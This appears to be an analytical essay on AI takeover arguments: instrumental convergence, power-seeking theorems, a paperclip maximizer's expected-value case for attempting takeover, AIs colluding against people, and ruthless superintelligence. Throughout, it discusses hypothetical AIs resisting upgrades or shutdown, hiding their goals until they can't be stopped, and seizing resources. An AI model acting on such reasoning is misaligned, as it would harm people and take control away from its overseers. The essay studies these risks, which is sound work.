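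Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree largely about what kind of AIs people will build. An AI service whose only goal is to check one design has no use for half the universe, so the AI that made the design has nothing to offer it. An AI with a long-term goal, such as making staples or paperclips, could gain from a bargain. Drexler's precautions are most convincing while people still choose which systems to use and what each of them knows, and the bargain Yudkowsky describes is more plausible once people have lost that control.

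### A bargain among three AIs

Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants to calculate digits of pi. Each controls 30% of the world's resources, people control the remaining 10%, and none of the AIs cares about people. A war among the AIs would destroy 40% of all resources, and each AI would have an equal chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 60 ÷ 3 = 20% from a war, which is less than the 30% it already has. So they keep the peace, which also spares people from a war they would probably not survive.

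The AIs then consider taking what people own. If the paperclip maximizer took all of it, that AI would have 40% of the total, and the other two would have reason to stop it before it became stronger. But if all three divided it equally, each would have about 33.3% and none would gain an advantage over the others. The three could therefore rob people together, even though their rivalry prevents any one of them from doing it alone.

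The result changes if people have bargaining power. Suppose they run the factories that make the AIs' computer chips. If attacked, they could wreck the factories, a loss to the AIs equal to 12% of the world's resources. Seizing 10% would then leave the AIs worse off. *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do* borrows the term "mutualism" from biology for a relationship in which each side provides something the other values, and lists it among the ways humans and powerful AIs might coexist. In this example, though, people would lose their protection once the AIs could make chips without them.

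Law could protect people for longer. The three AIs might agree that everyone, including people, keeps what they own. Each AI would have a reason to defend this rule, because if people can lose their property for being weak, the weakest AI might be next. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs legal rights, partly so that they have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. One commenter on the proposal worried that people might eventually end up as entertainers for very rich AIs. Property law is little help to people who have sold everything and can't earn a living. The AIs might also write a rule that protected only AIs, much as the powers in Berlin wrote rules for themselves.

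People would do better still if the third AI wanted them to live well, because it would refuse to join the robbery and would use its own 30% to help them. This makes having more AIs look attractive. *The Polarity Problem* compares a future under one superintelligence with a future under many, and asks readers to imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI shares our values is 27% with three AIs and 88% with twenty.

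But on average, eighteen of the twenty would not be friendly. If the AIs divided the universe according to their power, which Millidge suggests as a way out of a stalemate, a single friendly AI among twenty equals would get 5% of it. That might be plenty, given Bostrom's view that even a tiny share of the benefits could give everyone a long and good life. But if attacking is much easier than defending, one hostile AI could ruin everything, and the chance that all twenty are friendly is one in 10^20. These chances may not be independent, because developers using the same training methods might make the same mistakes.

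A friendly AI might also fall behind. Suppose two AIs start out the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it spends some of its income on people. The first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century, and nearly 100 times as large after five centuries. Millidge worries about this competition but also sees an advantage in having many AIs. If the first one turns out badly without taking over, people can learn from the failure and do better with the next, whereas with a singleton they would have to succeed the first time.

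### Whose values the AI should serve

Even people with complete control of an AI would disagree about what it should do. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that it makes no sense to call an AI aligned without saying for whom. He uses the economic concepts of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An AI can fail because its objective is wrong or because people can't see what it is doing. It can also succeed for one group of principals at another's expense.

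LaCroix gives the example of software that predicts crime from old arrest records. Arrests are a poor measure of crime because they partly reflect where the police chose to patrol. The residents most affected by the predictions also have the least power to correct them. Better data would fix the measurement problem but would not give residents more power, and software that did exactly what a police force wanted could still be unacceptable to the neighbourhood. LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a problem of governance, which engineers cannot solve alone.

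Yudkowsky puts the problem of making a superintelligence safe at all before the question of whose values it should have. In *AGI Ruin*, he considers two approaches: building it to want exactly what people would want if they had thought it through, and building it to accept correction. He thinks people can't do either on a first attempt. If he is right, arguing about whose values to give the machine is pointless, because a dictator and a parliament would both get one that makes something worthless, such as tiny molecular squiggles.

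LaCroix doesn't fully answer this. He says that an AI has no values of its own because people program its objective. People do program the objective of the AI in the factory story, but not that of a squiggle maximizer.

But there are good reasons to deal with governance early. An AI that reliably did what it was told could give a small group control over everyone else. People would find it easier to set up courts, elections and rules for sharing power before any group had such an AI than afterwards. They also don't need to know how to align a dangerous machine to decide not to build it.

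Simple arithmetic helps explain why each side thinks its own problem comes first. Suppose a good outcome requires both that developers can give an AI the values they intend and that they intend values most people can live with. If the chances of these are 10% and 50%, and are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 5%. Adding ten percentage points to the first chance raises the total to 10%, while adding them to the second raises it only to 6%. If the chances are instead 90% and 20%, the total is 18%. Adding ten points to the first then raises it to 20%, while adding them to the second raises it to 27%. People who expect squiggles have something like the first pair of numbers in mind, while people who mainly fear the owners of AI are closer to the second.

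In practice, the two problems make each other worse. A company that fears what its rival would do with a superintelligence has a reason to build one first. It may then skip some of the work needed to give the AI the values the company intends, and its rival may do the same.

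## The steps from a strange goal to human extinction

A paperclip maximizer could exist and never hurt anyone. It might sit in a locked room with one mechanical arm and one spool of wire, and make paperclips until the wire ran out. Or it might look only a second ahead, and bend wire very well without ever planning to get more. Even if someone builds a machine with this goal, the story ends in extinction only if four further premises are true:

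1. The machine makes long-range plans and acts on them.
2. Gaining resources and staying switched on help it to make paperclips.
3. It can gain decisive power, so that nobody is able to stop it.
4. Nothing in its goal protects people.

### The same means for many ends

A woman who wants to cure malaria and a man who wants to restore steam engines will probably both start by raising money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom named it in 2012. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

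The claim doesn't require a machine that fears death or enjoys power. Stuart Russell has pointed out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the same point about making paperclips in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grants that an AI would not automatically have a human lust for power, but nor would it automatically have a human sense of fairness or compassion.

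*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes one item on the list, goal preservation. It argues that an agent can change its goal without being irrational, because changing a goal is not the same as failing to pursue it. Even if that is right, a paperclip maximizer would rarely change its goal, since it would expect to make fewer paperclips if it did.

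Bostrom defines a convergent means as one that would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, all the world's steel would be useful to a paperclip maximizer, but trying to seize it might not be worth the risk.

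### A gamble for a trillion paperclips

Suppose the machine has two plans. It can go on running its factory as its owner wishes, which yields a billion paperclips for certain. Or it can try to take over the world's industry, with a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, it makes a trillion paperclips, and if it fails, people destroy it before it has made any. The expected output of the takeover plan is

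0.05 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 50,000,000,000.

A takeover attempt would yield, on average, fifty times as many paperclips as the safe plan, so the machine tries to take over. If the chance of success were only 0.05%, an attempt would yield 500 million paperclips on average, fewer than the safe plan would, and the machine would stay in its factory. The two plans have the same average output when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

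Neither calculation includes human welfare. With a 0.05% chance of winning, the machine leaves people alone because it would almost certainly lose, and its owner would be wrong to take this as goodwill. The machine would also have a reason to use its time in the factory to improve its chances.

The calculations assume that the machine values every extra paperclip as much as the last. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, suggests that designers could make an agent averse to risk or cap its utility. A machine with capped utility could still buy cameras and guards, as in the example of the order for a million paperclips. Risk aversion makes a takeover less attractive, but a little may not be enough to prevent an attempt. If the machine's utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, the safe plan would score about 31,600 and the takeover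 plan, with a 5% chance of success, would score 50,000. The machine would still attempt the takeover, although it would now need a chance of at least about 3.2%.

### The whole argument without paperclips

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, whatever unintended goal it had. They think any AI that can finish long projects in an unpredictable world needs the persistence of Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, and changes its tactics when they are blocked. Companies want AIs with this persistence because they are useful. But to such an AI, a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle like any other.

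They also expect training to produce goals that nobody intended. They don't try to guess which goals, but they think most would be very bad for people, for several reasons. An AI could use our air, water and bodies for other things. It might get rid of us to stop us from building a rival superintelligence. Even an AI that didn't treat people as a threat might build machines so fast that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

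To show that an AI could win, Bensinger and colleagues say a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each scientist would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan each one carefully and build tiny machines that run experiments much faster than people can.

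Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking what it wants. An economist might argue that the AI would do better to trade with us, citing Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. According to this law, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can spend the time operating. Bensinger and colleagues reply that once people had cars, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

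MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The chess comparison supports this estimate less well than it supports the claim about planning. Stockfish has complete information about the board and the rules, but an AI facing armies and power companies would have to learn many things by trial and error. The comparison to a nation of scientists is a better argument for decisive power, but it depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which may vary a lot between tasks such as writing software and designing a new kind of factory.

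Bensinger and colleagues also compare the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. The comparison supports their case only if training is at all like drawing a ticket. Much of the formal work on power-seeking has the same problem.

### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in Markov decision processes. These are simple model worlds made up of states, such as the positions in a computer game. The agent's actions move it from state to state, and a reward function assigns each state a number, its reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

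For example, suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one state forever, or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms. It cares only about where it ends up. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by going through the door. If there were 99 rooms behind the door, shutdown would be best in only one out of every hundred ways of assigning 100 different rewards.

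Turner and colleagues prove a general result. Under certain conditions, if one choice gives the agent at least a copy of every option that another gives it, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the minimum share favouring more options from half to three-quarters in one small example. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

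These results assume that the agent always finds the best possible course of action. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats this as a reasonable way to model high intelligence. The results also require a world with the right symmetries, so that one set of options contains a copy of another. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, whether or not anybody would build an agent with those rewards. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

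In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model that deals with resources directly. In it, an agent can move resources between regions of the universe. As Thorstad explains, they prove that the agent will strip a region of resources if it doesn't care about that region and gains something elsewhere. It will also strip a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

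The takeover gamble shows how this could happen. Suppose the machine's utility function subtracts ten paperclips for every person killed, and a successful takeover kills eight billion people. The prize falls from a trillion paperclips to 920 billion, and a 5% chance of it still has an expected value of 46 billion. The penalty would have to be about 123 paperclips per person before the machine preferred to stay in its factory, and a bigger prize would require a bigger penalty.

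### From "useful" to "catastrophic"

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) mainly objects that the case for extinction needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. They may show that power would help agents with many different goals, or even that many agents would pursue some power, but they need to show that many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad, for example, likes being paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

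He also doubts that counting states tells us much about what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, and designers could make AIs harmless by telling them about it. If we think instead that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, we can't infer that it would avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

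In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these acts at random, helping her would be the best act only a quarter of the time. This gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

These are good objections to predicting what a trained AI will do by counting possible goals, since designers don't choose rewards at random. They are weaker reasons to think the paperclip maximizer is safe. It has no scruples to weigh against the gains from robbing a bank, and we can see that more steel would let it make more paperclips without a theorem about most goals. The theorems matter more for a squiggle maximizer, or any other AI whose goal nobody knows.

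### Choosing a goal at random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we should treat the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, as if they had been picked at random, and asks what would follow. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to please Sia, and that Sia's desire for an outcome is as likely to be unusually strong as unusually weak. He also assumes that how much Sia likes one outcome is no evidence of how much it likes another.

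Under these assumptions, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is to go on calculating pi and the other is to kill everyone and use their atoms. With more than two actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of Sia choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds a tendency to preserve desires and to keep more choices open for later, but no general tendency to seek survival or resources. For example, if Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

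Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. In reply to comments on a draft, he said that critics should direct their objections at his choice of probabilities, and asked which ones they would use instead.

One reasonable answer is that many goals concern an amount of something. If a paperclip maximizer likes a future with a billion paperclips, it will like one with two billion better. So if we know how much it likes one future, we can infer a lot about how much it likes others, which Gallow's assumptions rule out. If training tends to produce goals of this sort, resources will be useful more often than his results suggest. But nobody has worked out the right probabilities, and they would depend on how developers train AIs.

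Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the probabilities and reaches a more mixed conclusion. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every prospect that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such a position, because a running machine can generally do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it.

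Real choices are rarely so simple. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which lets it do so for certain. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a half chance instead of a third. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power in any sense that would predict its choice.

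Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Almost any agent would find that chance tempting, unless it could already expect to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world with many powerful rivals. He also points out that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If several friends would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have complete power over the pizza, but people and a paperclip maximizer could not share the Earth's atoms so easily.

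### A machine afraid of its own successor

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a paperclip maximizer might not try to seize power even though it would like to have everything. He models a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones own. The paperclip AI begins with no strength but can spend resources to gain it. If each gain in strength brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI becomes the strongest agent and takes everything.

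Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and can gain power only by using an AI that specializes in gaining power. This gives the paperclip AI the same problem with its successor that we have with the paperclip AI. A successor that wanted only power would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take all its wire. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the successor on. It may still use research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips, because these can't take anything from it. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off.

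Gans's argument assumes that an AI must create another AI to gain a new ability, which is doubtful. A person can learn to negotiate or pick locks without creating somebody else to do it, and an AI might learn to hack computers by practising. Gans accepts that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal.

Even an AI that needed a specialist might not have to create one that wanted power for its own sake. It could copy itself and set the copy to work on weapons, keeping paperclips as the copy's final goal. Gans argues that a specialist whose goal was to get resources for the paperclip AI would never be certain it had enough power, and so would keep using up resources to get more. But a copy that wanted paperclips would have the same reason as the original to stop once more power no longer meant more paperclips. The original would still have to be confident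 that the copy shared its goal, which might be hard to check.

Gans also assumes that the paperclip AI would get nothing if it switched on the successor. If it had even a small chance of keeping control, the earlier calculation would apply. Given a choice between a certain billion paperclips and a possible trillion, it would switch the successor on unless its chance of keeping control was below one in a thousand, so a 5% chance would be more than enough.

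Trade could hurt people too. An AI that bought most of the world's steel would raise the price for everyone who needed it to build a house or a hospital. In a shorter article for the economics site VoxEU, Gans adds that a person might deliberately build an AI to acquire power, and considers this the greater risk.

### Which premises need evidence

Two of the four premises follow almost directly from the description of a paperclip maximizer. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a use for resources, such as wire and electricity, and for staying switched on. Its utility function has no term for people, so nothing in its goal protects them. For a real AI, both premises would be empirical claims, because its goal might be easy to satisfy or might include people's welfare. Developers would have to find out what goal their training had produced.

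The premise about long-range planning raises the conceptual question of whether a machine could finish a ten-year project without anything that deserves to be called a goal. It also raises the empirical question of whether companies will build machines that carry out such projects on their own, which depends partly on what customers will pay for.

Whether an AI could gain decisive power is almost entirely an empirical question. The answer depends on how fast the AI could develop new technology, how well people had protected their computers and factories, and whether other AIs hindered it. In the example, the machine attempts a takeover if its chance of success is 5% and stays in its factory if the chance is 0.05%. We can't determine from a theorem about power-seeking which figure is closer to the truth.

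## Whether having many goals would make the AI safer

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would risk everything to make more of them. Real AI models seem to have many goals, and some people take this as a reason to worry less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, when he objected to the claim that powerful AIs will inevitably seize power. He thinks this claim relies on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it with regard only to results.

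Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found something much messier. During pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, it picks up many humanlike motivations or "personas". He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

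Amodei thinks such models could still be dangerous. An AI might take a moral idea to an extreme and exterminate people because they eat animals, or decide that it is in a video game and has to kill all the other players. It might also just have a power-hungry personality, like someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the goal of their schemes.

MIRI answered the essay with a reply from Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Yudkowsky says people discussed a superintelligence that wants one thing because "you get exactly the same results" from one that wants two things, or a hundred, and it is easier to explain how a machine counts paperclips than how it adds up paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and so on. In his view, all that matters is that none of the things it wants is a galaxy full of beings who have fun and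 care about each other. He adds that we would seem monomaniacal to a creature that cared only about sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, because none of the many things we want is such a heap.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls Amodei's description a strawman, which is only half fair. MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition…* (2023) predicts that a full superintelligence will have resolved its inconsistencies and will pursue a particular goal, at least in how it behaves. So Amodei is right that his opponents expect a very coherent machine, though they argue for this openly. But they don't need its goal to be narrow, because a coherent goal can have many parts.

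### Dividing resources among several goals

Yudkowsky's claim that a hundred goals give the same result as one is partly mathematical. Suppose a machine makes *p* paperclips and *s* staples, and its utility is

*U* = 2*p* + 3*s*.

The machine gets 2 points for each paperclip and 3 for each staple, but a paperclip takes one unit of resources to make and a staple takes two. Each unit therefore earns 2 points if used for paperclips and 1.5 if used for staples. With 100 units, the machine scores 200 by making only paperclips, 150 by making only staples and 175 by splitting the units evenly. Paperclips earn more per unit however many units it has, so it never makes staples.

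Yudkowsky's giant clocks might be worth 1,000 points each. If a clock takes 600 units to make, it yields about 1.7 points per unit and the machine never builds one, but at 400 units the yield rises to 2.5 points per unit and the machine builds nothing else. With a utility function like this, a machine with a hundred goals puts all its resources into one of them, as a machine with a single goal would.

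Adding a term for people to the machine's goal might not save them either. Suppose the machine also gets a million points for every living person, which is as much as it gets for 500,000 paperclips, or about half a tonne of wire. A person's house, food and water weigh far more than that, so if the machine can make paperclips out of anything, it will get more points by turning them and the person into paperclips, and it will do so.

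The result changes if each extra unit spent on a goal adds less than the one before. Logarithms work this way, since doubling the amount always adds the same number of points. Suppose the machine gives *x* per cent of its resources to paperclips and *y* per cent to people's welfare, and its utility is

*U* = 99 ln *x* + 1 ln *y*, where *x* + *y* = 100.

Giving slightly more to paperclips adds utility at a rate of 99/*x*, and giving slightly more to people adds it at a rate of 1/*y*. Utility is highest when the two rates are equal, at *x* = 99 and *y* = 1. If people had only half a per cent, their rate would be 2 and the rate for paperclips about 1, so the machine would give people more.

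One per cent could be a lot. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so people with 1% of the Sun's light would have about twenty million times what the Earth now gets. Even a one-in-a-million share would be about two thousand times as much.

Other goals have a ceiling. Suppose a machine has two goals, each worth at most one point. Spending *x* units on the first earns 1 − e^(−*x*), and spending *y* units on the second earns 1 − e^(−*y*/100). The first goal gets to 99% of its ceiling after about 4.6 units, and the second after about 460. The best way to divide the resources depends on how much the machine has:

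| Total units | Units for the first goal | Units for the second goal | First goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 94.5 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 985.5 | 1.4% |

As the machine gains resources, it puts most of what is left over into the goal that levels off last. If the first goal is people's welfare, people still do well, because the machine never gives them less as it grows. If the goals are staples and paperclips, people get nothing. Someone who watched the machine while it had only four units of resources would not know it had a second goal.

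An AI has less reason to risk what it has for more if having more would add little to its goals. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended goals, such as wanting a high reward, may take very few resources to satisfy. It argues that developers should consider satisfying these goals as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very averse to risk and paying them for their work.

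The number of goals affects the AI's safety much less than whether one of them concerns living people and how quickly the returns on each goal diminish.

### The chance that one goal is humane

Yudkowsky thinks that more goals wouldn't help because each has practically no chance of being the right one. Suppose each goal independently has a chance *q* of leaving people living well. If *q* is one in a trillion, the chance that at least one of a hundred goals does is about one in ten billion, so the extra goals make no practical difference. But if *q* is 1%, the chance is 63%. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that *q* is tiny before he can ignore the number of goals.

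On the website for their book, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes humanlike goals more likely, but they don't think it helps much. They compare this to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, instead of the works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typos. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless.

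The comparison is misleading because monkeys type without any reference to *Hamlet*. A language model can write out long passages of the play because its training corrected its predictions against the real text. Training can produce a very unlikely result if the training process includes a check for it. But developers can check whether an AI acts kindly much more easily than whether it cares about anyone, so they may get only the kind behaviour. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the chance of real kindness is anywhere near as low as the monkeys' chance of writing *Hamlet*.

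In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith gives a reason to think the chance is higher. Evolution could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because for almost all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene. But language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in their training, so later training can use these concepts. Carlsmith grants that a machine can understand honesty without caring about it.

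*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly…* reproduces an exchange between Christiano and Soares on the same question. Christiano points out that people care at least a little about creatures too weak to bargain with them. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to helping such creatures get what they want. He argues that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that some of them are kind. He adds that people evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so, whereas AIs learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for treating people well. He thinks it absurd to put the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero, but he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

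Soares agrees that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well enjoy their future, but he doubts that it would find that way. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It might try to give babies what they want, and then have to decide whether they should grow up. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien species, we would rather teach it about friendship than simply fulfil its desires.

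In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's goals can interfere with each other. Someone who wants to preserve nature may still want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first change us to suit its other preferences. Or an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make everyone live the same excellent day over and over.

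These examples show a weakness in the logarithmic calculation. The machine's 1% for people helps them only if its idea of their welfare is close enough to theirs. An AI with partly human values may lack some human values entirely, rather than hold all of them at a low weight.

But the examples show only that caring can go wrong in many ways, not how often training would produce each one. Christiano's evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single species, which evolved rather than being trained. Soares himself says he isn't sure he would put more than 90% on his pessimistic view. That is very pessimistic, but far from the odds for monkeys.

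### Caring about how to act

The formulas so far score only outcomes. People also care about how they reach those outcomes. A chess player who badly wants to win a tournament may still refuse to poison her opponent, even if she is certain nobody would find out.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explored this difference in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He imagines a diner who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on all evening. Whether this is foolish depends on what she cares about. If she cares about the final pizza, she is wasting her money, but if she cares about what happens along the way and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, she is getting cheap entertainment.

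Byrnes then sketches a paperclip maximizer that lets people switch it off. It rates each plan separately on how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that wanted humans to be in control in the end could overthrow them now and hand power back a thousand years later.

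Such a machine would also have a reason to keep its concern for human control. It would rate any plan to delete that concern, or to build a successor without it, very poorly on keeping humans in control.

Whether having many goals makes the machine safer depends largely on how it combines its ratings. Suppose it can make a billion paperclips with humans in control, or a trillion by overthrowing them. If it scores one point per paperclip and adds a bonus for leaving humans in control, the bonus has to be more than 999 billion points to prevent a takeover. If the score for paperclips can never go above 1, a bonus of 2 is enough, no matter how many paperclips a takeover would produce.

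Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to make an AI learn the idea of human control reliably, or what the AI would do in strange situations where the idea breaks down. One commenter told him to write the proposal as mathematics for a toy world, since researchers at MIRI had worked on the problem more concretely and failed.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can be useful even if it is imperfect. He accepts that small errors in an AI's values could ruin the result if the AI is going to remake the universe according to them. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive or overpower people, and he thinks such refusals could work even if the AI's reasons for them were quite alien. He compares this to image-recognition software, which is reliable enough for many jobs even though carefully altered pictures can fool it in ways that would never fool a person.

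Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in this approach. If an AI's scruples rule out one plan, but it also cares about distant results, it may look for the most similar plan that its scruples allow. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien scruples in AIs smarter than we are, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

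Mowshowitz also objects that an AI doesn't have to care only about results to want power. An AI that tried to be virtuous could conclude that gaining power would be good, and an AI that followed rules could gain power without breaking them. He is right that scruples don't remove the attraction of power, but they can rule out some ways of getting it. An AI that would buy metal but never steal it is much safer than a paperclip maximizer.

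### Whether powerful AIs would become ruthless

There are practical reasons to expect AIs that aren't fanatical. Most customers don't want a maximizer. A shopkeeper who asks an AI what colour to paint the shop wants a good answer today, not a slightly better one after a year of research. Developers also get rid of AIs they catch doing harm. A paperclip maximizer that learns from its developers that its next version will make staples has to resist at once, even if it will probably fail, while an AI with less rigid goals can accept the upgrade and carry on working.

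If AIs become more capable gradually, developers will have many chances to remove fanatical AIs, but they can remove only the ones they notice. A maximizer that expects to keep its goal can behave perfectly until it is powerful enough that they can't stop it. Until then, developers who reward good behaviour will reward the maximizer too.

Competition could also favour ruthless AIs. In a 2024 comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Byrnes repeated that an AI could be powerful and still respect norms for their own sake. But he argued that, other things being equal, an AI that cares only about the distant future will have more influence on it, because it can follow norms when it needs a good reputation and break them whenever it expects to get away with it. He added that an AI may not need allies if it can make copies of itself, but he was not sure how much these advantages would matter.

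By February 2026 he was much gloomier about what people would build. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that superintelligent AI will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. This is compatible with his earlier view, because a decent machine can be possible even if nobody knows how to make one.

His argument starts from the fact that an AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be acting at random. He thinks there are, in practice, only two explanations for how it finds actions that work. Either it imitates people, or it wants certain results and searches for whatever actions will bring them about.

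Byrnes thinks today's language models aren't ruthless because they get most of their abilities from imitation. But an AI that searches for results may find that drugging a person works best if its designers reward it when the person is happy. If they punish it for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes doesn't believe imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he thinks developers will have to build a new kind of AI that searches for results, or change language models until they do. He expects the result to be ruthless either way.

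Byrnes explains what imitation lacks by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. Humanity built language, science and industry without anyone teaching it how. For the models to do the same, they would need some way of selecting which of their new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection would have to be based on the ideas' results, and that over the centuries its effects would overwhelm whatever the models had learned from human writing.

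A commenter replied that a model that imitated people well enough would also imitate how they invent things, which people do without being ruthless. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that carries over to a completely new subject.

Byrnes may have underestimated language models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and they have gone much further since. By Byrnes's reasoning, a model that gets far beyond human knowledge must be searching for results, and we should expect it to be ruthless unless somebody has found a way to prevent that. If models keep making discoveries and their ordinary training keeps them decent, his argument will be seriously weakened.

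People are the best example of minds that can be inventive without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave us. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats them as a possible starting point for designing kinder machines, but says nobody yet knows what code would produce these instincts.

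## Whether calling the outcome bad assumes a theory of value

Almost everyone who tells the paperclip story assumes it ends badly. The claim that the machine would turn the Earth into paperclips is descriptive, but calling this a catastrophe is normative and requires a premise about what is good or bad. Some critics suspect that this premise is just a human preference for human things.

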